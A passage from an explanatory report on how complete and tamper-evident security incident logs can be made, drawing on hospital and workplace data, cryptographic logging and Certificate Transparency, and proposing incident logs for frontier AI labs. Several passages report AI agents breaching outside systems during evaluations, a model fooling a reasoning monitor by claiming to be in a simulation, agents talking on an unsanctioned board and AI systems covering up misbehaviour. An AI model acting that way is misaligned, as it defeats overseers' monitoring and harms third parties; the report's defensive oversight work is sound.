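The two lists cannot show which row is right. Sangnawakij and colleagues consider positive dependence (a ratio above 1) the most likely case in reality, so it is safest to treat 61% as a ceiling. A low result is good evidence that a log is poor, but a high result is less conclusive.

The formula can also overestimate the number of events. If guards log mostly door faults and the reviewers are software engineers who find mostly faulty permissions, the lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be far too high. Estimating physical and computer events separately would reduce this problem, but each estimate would rest on fewer events.

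### Choosing what to review at random

Reviewers can remove some of the dependence by choosing at random where to look. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025) applies this idea to counting cases of a disease in a closed group, such as a retirement community. One source is the people who happened to test positive, who may be very different from everyone else. The other is a random sample of the whole group. Researchers choose the sample without regard to who has already been tested, so the two sources are independent by design.

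A site could test its log by sampling guard shifts. Reviewers might choose 73 of the year's 1,095 eight-hour shifts by lottery and examine everything that happened in them. If they found 20 events and the log contained 12 of them, they would estimate that the log was 60% complete. The confidence interval would be wide, roughly 36% to 81%, so a useful test would need more shifts.

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) also requires, for this design, that researchers can reach almost everyone they select and that the test identifies cases without error. A site could meet the first condition by keeping all the records for every shift. The second is much harder to meet, because a reviewer reading one night's records will find an unlocked door but probably not a sleeping guard. Random selection prevents reviewers from looking only where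 the log is good, but it does not help them recognise subtle events.

### Staging failures

A seeded test event is a failure that a tester stages to see whether it gets logged. The tester might disconnect the alarm on a door while a hidden officer watches the door, or give an old account permission to read a dummy file labelled as model weights. Before each test, the tester records the time, place and expected entry in a file that the security department cannot open. After the logging deadline, the tester checks the log and marks any entry about the staged failure as a test, so that it does not distort the trends.

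A tester who stages failures knows exactly how many occurred, which is an advantage over the other methods. If staff log 27 of 30 staged failures, the measured rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 98%. That range is too wide to tell a good log from a mediocre one, so 30 tests are too few. The next table shows how many tests a site needs to claim a given level of completeness with 95% confidence.

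| Completeness claimed | Tests needed if staff miss none | Tests needed if staff miss one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

The test uses 59 failures because that is the smallest number that keeps a worse log's chance of passing by luck below 5%. If staff log 95% of failures, the chance that they log 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. With 58 tests, the chance is just over 5%. A site that staged one failure a week would need almost 14 months to finish. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of failure it staged, so a site that disconnected 59 door alarms would not learn whether staff log failures in account permissions.

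Staff who recognise the tests will distort the result. If they normally log 60% of failures, but recognise half the tests and log all of those, the measured rate will be 80%. They may recognise tests because they always happen on weekday mornings, or because the same auditor has just signed in at the gate. Some staff might instead ignore a failure they recognise as a test, which would make the log look less complete than it is.

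Testers can reduce this risk by varying when they stage failures and telling as few people as possible. They can also compare how staff treat real and staged failures. If entries for staged failures appear within 20 minutes and entries for real ones take ten hours, staff probably know which are which. A large gap between methods is another warning. If a log scores 90% on staged failures but 61% on the two-source estimate, the staged failures are probably too easy or too easy to recognise.

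### How much other fields fail to record

#### Hospitals

The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has measured how much hospitals' incident systems miss. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, estimated that the systems had captured only 14% of the events in which medical care harmed patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people.

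The study used much the same design as the random review of shifts. Investigators randomly sampled 780 of the nearly one million patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened their records, and doctors then examined the suspicious cases and identified 302 harmful events. The investigators asked the hospitals whether their incident systems contained each event. The hospitals answered for 293 of the events, and their systems had captured 40 of those.

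Staff were not much better at reporting the most serious cases. According to HHS OIG, they reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Whether an event looked like an incident seemed to matter more. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Administrators thought staff had not recognised 62% of all the events as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but this time had not.

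The 14% may be too low. The investigators asked about events two years after they happened, and some hospitals may have lost the reports or withheld them for fear of lawsuits. But lost reports seem unlikely to explain most of the gap, since the administrators also gave reasons why staff had not reported the events.

HHS OIG's July 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals often missed events because they defined harm narrowly. It traced 299 events among 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018, and the hospitals had missed 49% of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. That rate is much lower than the one from ten years earlier, but the two may not be fully comparable because the later study also counted events that hospitals had captured in other surveillance systems.

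Even obvious injuries can go unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that led to major injury and hospitalization among Medicare-enrolled residents.

#### Workplace injuries

Many US employers must keep a log of injuries for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses these logs for an annual survey. Injured workers can also claim workers' compensation, an insurance scheme with separate records, so researchers can compare the two sources.

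Boden and Ozonoff matched individual cases from both sources in six states for 1998 to 2001, counting only injuries that kept people off work long enough to qualify for compensation. Assuming the sources were independent, they estimated that the BLS survey had captured between 51% and 76% of injuries, depending on the state, and had missed almost 340,000, including about 69,000 that were in neither source.

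They expected the sources to be positively dependent, because the same employee may fill in both sets of forms and an injury rarely enters either system unless the worker tells a supervisor. They therefore repeated the calculation with higher odds ratios. The table gives the survey's estimated completeness in three of the states.

| State | Odds ratio 1 | Odds ratio 3 | Odds ratio 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
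| West Virginia | 76% | 73% | 71% |
| Minnesota | 68% | 58% | 53% |
| New Mexico | 51% | 43% | 37% |

The estimate for West Virginia hardly changes because the state's compensation system had captured about 91% of injuries (assuming independence), leaving few for both sources to miss. A two-source test of a security log should therefore use the most complete second source available, even if it costs more.

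Other studies have found similar or larger gaps. Boden and Ozonoff cite one from Michigan, where the BLS survey captured only 32% of injuries, and one from the Netherlands, where employers had reported 35.6% to the government. But researchers disagree about the size of the undercount, and BLS (2008) noted that some had concluded it was small. The survey can also differ from the logs, because the BLS figures omit injuries that an employer logs after returning the survey form.

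#### What applies to security logs

The percentages do not apply directly to a nuclear plant or an AI lab. Most entries in a security log concern failures that hurt nobody, which are easier to overlook than an injured patient, and an intruder may try to hide what happened. But guards have a narrower job than nurses and a more specific list of what to record. None of the 34 hospitals whose administrators HHS OIG interviewed had a list of events that staff were required to report.

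The reasons for the gaps are more likely to transfer. An AI lab's staff would probably log a stolen laptop, which resembles a patient's fall. They might not log an agent's failed attempt to reach a forbidden network address, because this may happen often and nobody has made an obvious mistake. Injured workers have little reason to check their employer's log, because their benefits do not depend on it. Similarly, a failed alarm usually has no victim who would notice a missing entry.

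The bodies that accredit US hospitals told HHS OIG that they looked mainly at how hospitals used incident reports. They did not examine how hospitals collected them unless something else pointed to a problem. A security inspector who reads only the log would make the same mistake. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has used any of these methods to measure how complete a nuclear plant's security log is.

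### What Anthropic's searches can show

Anthropic has not published a completeness rate for a security log, but its searches for incidents in 2026 came close to testing whether a log was complete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and by 24 July had found the three breaches it disclosed on 30 July.

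The main delay was therefore in noticing the breaches, the earliest of which dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, realised that the test machines were connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either, so their incident records would not have helped.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic found that the first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth breach, made in January by an early version of Opus 4.6. Any review that starts from a list of places to look will miss events outside that list.

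Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known breaches again and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known breaches again works like a small seeded test, but it is weak evidence that the search found everything. A search that catches only half of such breaches would still find all four about one time in 16. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. The first stage looked for internet access, so it could have missed an agent that broke into something on the company's own network.

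Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three breaches it had studied in depth. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the attack by Mythos 5. The model's reasoning repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. If a lab used monitors of this type both to fill its log and to check it, they could both miss the same event. The two lists would then agree closely, and the Chapman formula would suggest that few events were missing.

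Random sampling would not help much with breaches this rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, so a sample of 10,000 from 481 million transcripts would almost certainly contain none of them. A better test would be for an outside body to hide 59 transcripts altered to show realistic breaches among the genuine ones, without telling the people who run the search. METR would be well placed to do this because it has agreed to investigate the four incidents and has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts. Its report of 5 November covered Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, not the breaches, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* It is unconfirmed whether METR has published its findings on the breaches.

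## Making entries hard to alter or delete

Somebody can falsify an accurate entry before an inspector reads it. Suppose the log at Salem and Hope Creek had correctly shown the guard reaching his post at 6:28 a.m., after 18 minutes, and that a week later, with an inspection due, somebody changed 6:28 to 6:19. Editing an ordinary computer file this way takes a few seconds and may leave no trace.

The keeper of a log might alter or delete entries to avoid blame. A system administrator can usually edit any file, and an intruder will want to remove the signs of a break-in. At an AI lab, a software agent with write access could also alter the log, on someone's instructions or in pursuit of some other goal. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assume that even the log's operator is dishonest. They think it may be impossible to stop the operator from tampering,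 so they aim to ensure that tampering is detected.

### Ordinary precautions

The simplest precaution is never to overwrite an entry. If entry 212 gives the wrong time, staff leave it alone and add entry 219, which gives the right time, the reason for the correction and the name of the person making it. Nuclear plants need a method like this anyway, because they often learn the cause of a failure after the 24-hour deadline for the entry.

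A site can also have different people write the entries and run the computer that stores them. Guards and supervisors can then add entries but not change old ones, and administrators have no reason to add any. This fails if the two groups cooperate or if administrators give themselves the other group's permissions.

Write-once storage, such as a recordable disc, physically prevents changes. Schneier and Kelsey write in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, so preventing it requires write-once hardware or a paper printout. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. But someone with physical access to a disc can still destroy it or replace it with one containing a false history.

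### Chaining the entries together

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes for a text of any length, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different result. In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's fingerprint from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Crosby and Wallach write this as Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ), where Cᵢ is the new fingerprint, H is the hash function, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, Xᵢ is the new entry and ‖ joins the two.

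In a toy version of the chain, each entry contains only the number of minutes that guards took to cover a failed alarm. Each new fingerprint is the previous one multiplied by 7, plus the minutes, with only the last two digits kept. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Minutes | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 said 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 08 | 08 |
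| 2 | 18 | 74 | 65 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 61 |
| 4 | 9 | 77 | 36 |

If somebody changes 18 to 9 but doesn't update the stored fingerprints, anyone who repeats the sums gets 65 for the second entry instead of 74. Deleting the entry or swapping it with another would also break the chain. The toy function is easy to cheat, since 118 minutes would give the same fingerprint as 18, but nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

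### Depositing the latest fingerprint

The keeper can defeat a chain by rebuilding it. After changing entry 2, he recalculates every later fingerprint and stores the right-hand column in place of the original. The new chain is consistent, and a computer could rebuild a log of several thousand entries in well under a second.

He cannot do this undetected if an outside party already holds the number 77. The altered log ends in 36, and with a real hash function he could not find a plausible false history that ended in the deposited value. The outside party needs only the latest fingerprint, because it depends on every entry before it. It also learns nothing useful about the site's weaknesses, since nobody can work backwards from 32 bytes to the entries. (A short, predictable entry could be guessed and checked against its fingerprint, so a careful site adds a random number to each entry first.)

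The NRC lost a similar check in 1995, when plants stopped sending it copies of their logs. Fingerprints of the logs would restore that check without giving the agency a list of each plant's weak points.

The keeper can still rewrite anything added since the last deposit. If a site deposits a fingerprint every midnight, a supervisor who records a time of 6:28 one morning has until midnight to change it to 6:19. Depositing one every few minutes would leave only a few minutes for such changes, and would be easy because the site sends only 32 bytes each time.

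A deposit also helps only if somebody later compares it with the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular fingerprint is free to change the entries it covers. If the keeper destroys the whole log, the deposit proves that the log existed but cannot restore it, so the site needs a second copy of the log somewhere else.

### Limiting what an intruder can change

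Schneier and Kelsey considered a machine that only occasionally contacts a trusted computer and that an intruder may take over between contacts. The machine starts with a secret key, which the trusted computer also knows, and uses it to put a mathematical seal on the first entry. It then hashes the key to make a new one, destroys the old key and seals the next entry with the new one.

An intruder who takes over after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501. He can calculate later keys but not earlier ones, because a hash cannot be reversed. He could delete the first 500 entries but not forge replacements, and the trusted computer would detect the loss at the next contact.

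This method protects a log better against intruders than against the people who keep it. Whoever holds the first key can calculate all the others and rewrite everything, so the trusted computer should not belong to the department that writes the log. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest fingerprints. If a site's alarm system, repair database and incident log did this every hour, someone would have to rewrite all three to change one, though this helps less if one administrator runs them all.

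### Proving one entry without showing the rest

To check one old entry in a hash chain against the latest fingerprint, an inspector needs data on every entry after it. A Merkle tree avoids this. The computer hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single fingerprint remains, which the site deposits.

Suppose a log has eight entries and an inspector wants to check the third. The keeper hands over entry 3 and three fingerprints: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 combined, and one for entries 5 to 8 combined. The inspector hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each of the three fingerprints in turn. If the final result matches the deposited top fingerprint, entry 3 was in the log when that fingerprint was deposited. The inspector does not see any other entry during the check.

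Each step up the tree covers twice as many entries, so doubling the length of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 steps, so the proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a log of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for breaches, the proof would take at most 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

Crosby and Wallach built a working version and tested it on 80 million events. Its proofs, which included more than the minimum, were about 3 kilobytes, while a hash chain could need 800 megabytes. A hash chain would work just as well for a nuclear plant that makes 60 entries a year.

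The same tree can show that nobody has altered or deleted earlier entries. An inspector who kept the top fingerprint from January can ask for proof that December's log starts with the same entries in the same order. For the log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof takes at most 21 hashes, according to the formula in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013).

In Crosby and Wallach's design, staff can also label entries when they make them, for example as access-control failures. The computer hashes the labels too, and a branch of the tree carries a label if any entry below it does. The keeper can then prove that he has handed over every entry with that label, or that he deleted only those whose retention period had ended. The proof depends on staff having labelled the entries correctly.

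### Trusted time stamps

A time-stamping service receives a fingerprint, adds the date and time, signs the result and sends it back. The internet standard RFC 3161 sets out the format. Haber and Stornetta proposed linking time stamps in a chain in a 1991 paper.

A time stamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time. That would help enforce the 24-hour limit for nuclear logs, since the rule does not require staff to record when they wrote an entry. If the entry for the broken alarm on door 14 has a stamp from 7:06 a.m. on 12 March, nobody can have written it in April. But the stamp does not prove that staff discovered the failure at 2:10 a.m. The only evidence for that is still the supervisor's statement.

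Stamps on separate entries are also easy to abuse. A keeper could get one stamp for a version of an entry with the time 6:28 and another for a version with 6:19, then produce whichever suits him. This is harder if the stamps cover a single numbered chain and the service, or another outside party, keeps its own list of the stamps. *Auditable logs?*, a mailing-list discussion, recommends both getting the fingerprint signed and filing it with a third party.

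### What happened when the web tried this

A website proves its identity with a digital certificate signed by a company called a certificate authority. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. The attack led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built on Merkle trees. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless at least two logs have accepted it.

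The logs have since exposed mistakes that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address belonging to the network company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it should have noticed sooner. The first certificate had been public for more than 18 months when outsiders reported the problem in September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two private reports before a message on a public mailing list got their attention.

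Cloudflare also called it fortunate that Fina had logged the certificates. Browsers require logging, but most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not, so the certificates would have worked unlogged in software that trusted Fina. The log's mathematics kept the entries intact, but the browsers' refusal to accept unlogged certificates gave certificate authorities a reason to make entries. Staff usually have no such incentive to log security failures, because a new door switch works whether or not anyone logged the old one's failure. A site could create one by refusing to release the replacement part without a log number.

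Certificate Transparency logs have failed fairly often. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 failures from 2016 to 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. He attributes only one to a security compromise. In six cases, operators issued signed receipts for certificates that never appeared in the log. Ayer recommends issuing a receipt only after storing a signed top fingerprint that covers the entry. A security log could follow the same rule when confirming that a guard's entry has been saved.

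Hardware faults can look like tampering. In 2021 a single wrong bit made the Yeti 2022 certificate log unusable, according to Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021). Web users noticed nothing, because the system does not depend on any one log. A site with only one copy of its incident log would have a broken chain and could not show whether tampering or a hardware fault had caused it.

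Monitoring can also fail. When data went missing from one of Cloudflare's logs in 2025, the company's monitor detected and recorded the fault but did not alert anyone (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*).

A dishonest operator could also show different versions of a log to different people. In 2013 Laurie, Langley and Kasper wrote that readers could detect this by comparing top fingerprints, so they did not need to trust the log blindly. In the revised standard, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling say that users must treat each log as a trusted third party, because the standard provides no way for them to make this comparison. The comparison is easier for a security log, which has far fewer readers, because the regulator and the auditor can check that they hold the same fingerprint.

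### Records of AI agents

Researchers have applied these methods to AI agents. *Right to History* (2026) adapts the Certificate Transparency design to record an agent's actions at the operating-system level. *NovaFabric* (2026) seals the record of each agent's run with a trusted time stamp and adds it to a Merkle tree. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and deposits fingerprints on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers copy. Deposits outside the developer's control matter because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes, outsiders must still trust the operator if it alone keeps the log.

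These are research proposals, and no frontier developer is confirmed to protect its incident log this way. They record what agents do, which is closer to a door's access record than to a log of failures. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and a recorder connected only to their approved tools would have missed those messages.

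### False and missing entries

None of these methods can detect an entry that was false when written or an event that staff left out. The table applies when a site deposits a fingerprint of its log every midnight and an inspector later checks the log against that fingerprint.

| What somebody does | Would the inspector detect it from the fingerprints? |
|---|---|
| Changes 6:28 to 6:19 a week later | Yes |
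| Changes it the same afternoon | No |
| Writes 6:19 in the first place | No |
| Deletes an entry from last month | Yes, but the text is lost unless there is another copy |
| Adds an entry today and dates it last month | Yes, last month's fingerprints do not cover it |
| Never logs the event | No |

The real entry at Salem and Hope Creek had the false time, 6:19, from the start, so a hash chain would have preserved it. Kelsey acknowledged this limit in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), writing that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". An intruder who controls the machine can leave his break-in out of the log. Schneier and Kelsey add that he could also log a fake attack hours after the real one, which would mislead investigators about when he got in.

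Protecting the log still makes lying riskier. A supervisor who writes 6:19 has to commit to that time before he knows what the card readers or cameras will show. If the site protects those records in the same way, he cannot later change them or the log to make them match.

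## Setting up a log at a frontier AI lab

No law specifies what a frontier AI developer must put in a security incident log, so a lab that wants one has to make the decisions that the NRC made for nuclear plants. It must choose which failures to log, which to report as well, and how fast. It must also decide who writes and closes the entries and who outside the company can read them.

Several published proposals help with parts of this, although none describes a running log of harmless failures. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety information with governments, independent experts and each other. When it was written, the main US requirement was an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in 2025. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari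 and colleagues, 2026) sets out what developers should tell regulators about the models their own staff use. The table compares both papers with Ortega's incident regime, the recommendations that Arnold and Llerena made after the Hugging Face breach, and the "embedded evaluators" (outside researchers who work inside a lab) that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026.

| Proposal | What outsiders would learn | How fast | Who would learn it |
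|---|---|---|---|
| Kolt and colleagues | Safety incidents, near misses and full reports on unauthorised access to weights | Left open | Governments, independent experts and participating developers |
| Ortega | Any event that weakens the safety argument for a released model | Within 24 hours of discovery | A government agency that can investigate and order changes |
| Delaney and colleagues | Security incidents, staff violations and numbers of people with access | Every three months, or 14 days if an event undermines the safety argument | Regulators, partly in a confidential annex |
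| Arnold and Llerena | Model theft, loss of control and other security failures, even without harm | A short notice first if a full report would delay repairs; periodic reports for many events | State and federal governments, allies and sometimes the public |
| Embedded evaluators | What the developer agrees to show them | Set by contract | The evaluators, who may publish a redacted report |

### Which failures to log

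A log of only the events that caused harm would be almost empty. Ortega proposes a broader test, in which the developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a model. The case is a structured argument that the model does not pose a national security risk, with evidence for each claim. Any event that weakens a claim counts as an incident. If the developer claimed that its filters would stop people from using the model for cyberattacks, and someone used it to write fraudulent emails to power company staff, the developer would have to report that.

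Ortega prefers this test to asking whether an event "could plausibly lead to" serious harm, because the staff on call may not know enough about, say, water treatment to answer. Under his test, experts do most of the thinking in advance. He concedes that developers could make fewer events count as incidents by making fewer claims, and suggests that an agency check each case for broad claims. But he doesn't say how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. A developer could argue that one broken alarm does not weaken a claim as broad as "our weights are secure".

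A list of failed protections is easier to use for a log, because an engineer can see that a monitor has stopped without working out how that affects an argument. The lab can add a catch-all, like the one in the nuclear rule, for anything else that reduces security below the level in its own plan. The last column of the table shows which parts are inferences from rules in other sectors and which parts the AI proposals support.

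| Failure | Log it if | Report it too if | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess permission on weight storage | An account could read or change weights without needing to | Someone used the permission, or the lab cannot show that nobody did | Inferred from the nuclear log rule and the pathogen rule on losses |
| Shared credentials | Several people can use one account that reaches restricted systems | The account read or changed weights and the lab cannot tell who was using it | Inferred from the same rules |
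| Disabled monitoring | A monitor failed or somebody switched it off | Staff did not put a substitute in place in time | Inferred from the nuclear rule on failed alarms |
| Escape from a test environment | An agent got out or tried to | It got out | Delaney and colleagues for attempts; Arnold and Llerena for loss of control |
| Badge or door failure | It could have let someone reach weights or restricted systems | Someone got in, or staff did not cover the door in time | Inferred from the nuclear rule |

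Delaney and colleagues want a low threshold for recording a model's unauthorised actions, because the purpose is to find warning signs. They would also record employees' breaches of security rules "whether or not malicious intent was established". A lab that did this would avoid a weakness of the nuclear rules, which let a site decide for itself that nobody meant harm.

Such a log can discourage staff from looking for faults, since a lab that searches harder will have a longer log. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena suggest setting minimum standards for risk assessments and letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. A lab can similarly fix a schedule of searches in advance and record how each failure was found. A log of 100 failures, 90 of them found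 by the lab's own checks, is a better sign than a log of ten, nine of them found by outsiders.

### What to report, and how fast

Arnold and Llerena argue that current laws require a developer to know too much before it has to report. For example, a developer may not know whether a model deceived it until after the investigation that a report should start. They would base the duty to report on how much the government or the public could learn about risk from an event. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures could all qualify. They would accept a wide range of events because each report would be short.

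This is a sensible aim for a law, but it is hard for a duty officer to apply on a night shift. The officer may decide in good faith that nobody could learn anything from an event. A fixed list of events that must be logged is safer. The two most important are any loss of control over the model weights and any escape by an agent from its test environment.

The proposals' deadlines look inconsistent but could work together:

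- **Log entry:** within 24 hours of discovery. This is an inference from the nuclear rule.
- **Brief notice of a reportable event:** within 24 hours, as Ortega proposes. He would ask for an account of what happened, its effects and what the developer has done about it.
- **New safety argument:** within 14 days if the event seriously undermined the old one, as Delaney and colleagues propose.
- **Summary of everything else:** every three months, which matches the normal schedule for the risk summaries that California already requires.

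Ortega defends the 24-hour reporting deadline as a compromise between the developer's need to consult experts and the agency's need to contain the harm. He points out that US laboratories have the same deadline for telling the National Institutes of Health that an organism has escaped containment.

A lab also has to decide what counts as the time of discovery when software detects a failure before a person does. Suppose a monitor raises an alert on Friday night and nobody opens it until Monday. If the deadline runs from Monday, the lab gains time by leaving alerts unread. Counting from the alert avoids this, but makes entries late whenever the monitor raises more alerts than staff can read. The lab could count from the alert for failures involving weights and test environments, count from when a person first reads the alert for everything else, and record both times in every entry. Nuclear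 practice offers little guidance, because its definition of discovery assumes that a person notices the event.

### Who writes an entry and who closes it

The engineer who finds a failure usually understands it best but may also have caused it, while security staff are more detached but hear about it later. As a practical compromise, software can open the log entry with the time, account and system, the engineer can describe what happened, and a security officer can classify the failure.

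AI agents should not be able to change or close log entries, especially entries about themselves. METR argued in October 2026 that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore treat the tools for observing them as critical to security. The same month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had found others in Anthropic's systems in March.

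Agents probably should not be able to read the log either. Delaney and colleagues advise developers who are deciding what to remove from public summaries to consider that a misbehaving AI system might read them. A full log would be far more useful to such a system, because it would show which monitors had failed and for how long.

Someone outside the team responsible for the failure should close each entry, after seeing evidence that the repair works. Changing an event from reportable to log-only should require two people and a written reason. Both rules are inferences from the ways nuclear sites have kept events out of the record. A senior manager also needs a monthly list of overdue repairs. The six companies that signed the White House accord each agreed to set up a board committee, which could receive this list.

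#### Legal exposure

Company lawyers will object that an entry could become evidence against the lab. They have a point, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its published safety framework, and an entry might prove that it did.

Kolt and colleagues propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that protects companies from liability arising from what they report. A broad version could also protect negligent companies. A narrower one might stop a regulator from fining a lab over a failure that it logged on time and repaired, while still letting injured people sue. Kolt and colleagues also worry that a company may not want to risk reporting unless its competitors do too. They suggest, among other solutions, that every participant pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

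Until a legislature creates a safe harbour, a lab can reduce its legal risk by keeping entries factual. Staff can record that "the account could read the weights" and leave legal conclusions, such as "we breached our framework", to the lawyers. Leaving the event out also carries legal risk. Uber's former security chief was convicted in 2022 for concealing a data breach from regulators.

### Who outside can read it

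A complete log would show an attacker where a lab's defences are weak, which is a good reason not to publish it but a weaker reason to keep it from all outsiders. Delaney and colleagues would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators, because details of access rules and monitoring could help a malicious employee. The public would get a summary of the rest.

Attackers can also target the outsiders who read the log. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential that lets software use a model, and had later probed its public systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. A lab can limit this risk by letting outsiders read the log on the lab's computers instead of giving them a copy. A separate depositary could hold the log's fingerprints.

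Kolt and colleagues look for four qualities in a government recipient: good information security, technical competence, independence and the capacity to act. No obvious candidate has all four.

| Possible reader | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State office | Already has legal authority to receive incident reports | May lack technical staff |
| Federal agency | Best placed to act on national security risks | No general duty on developers to show it a log |
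| Embedded evaluator | Technical skill and close access | The lab chooses the evaluator and sets the terms |
| Commercial auditor | Experience of checking records | The lab pays, and may be a client for other work |
| Another developer | May recognise the same fault in its own systems | Is a competitor |

According to Arnold and Llerena, some state laws also restrict what an agency can share from developers' assessments of internal use, so a warning might never reach the federal officials who could act on it. Kolt and colleagues would let competing developers receive each other's incident reports only if they contributed their own. This exchange could work for a description of a fault and its repair, but few labs would show a rival the full log.

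Embedded evaluators are the most promising readers of the log, if the terms are right. A researcher at Redwood told NPR that test results may reveal little about behaviour outside the test settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). A log could help with this limit of outside testing because it also records what went wrong during ordinary work.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the rival developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they monitored AI use. This weakens the argument that a log is too secret for anyone outside the lab to read.

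Anthropic promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. The first evaluator is Accenture, a consulting firm, which will work through its AI business, Faculty. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers give it free use of their models.

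On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI says the evaluators may see source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, but it does not mention a general log of security failures.

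Apollo's terms with OpenAI show what an outside reader of a log might be able to publish. Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo about an event missing from the log and no other record showed it, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Apollo could then say only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited its conclusions.

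Other contracts may be stricter. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports.

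A lab that wants outsiders to trust its log should let the reader see every entry, including closed and reclassified ones, and choose which to investigate. The reader should also be free to publish how many entries there were and whether the lab refused access to any. The first condition comes from nuclear practice, and the second extends Apollo's terms.

### Nine days of access to model weights

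Suppose a lab discovers that a service account, an account used by programs rather than people, has been able to read a model's weights for nine days. There is no sign that anyone used this access, and a security engineer revokes it 40 minutes after the discovery. The log entry below records this incident, using invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Discovered | 14 May, 10:20 a.m. |
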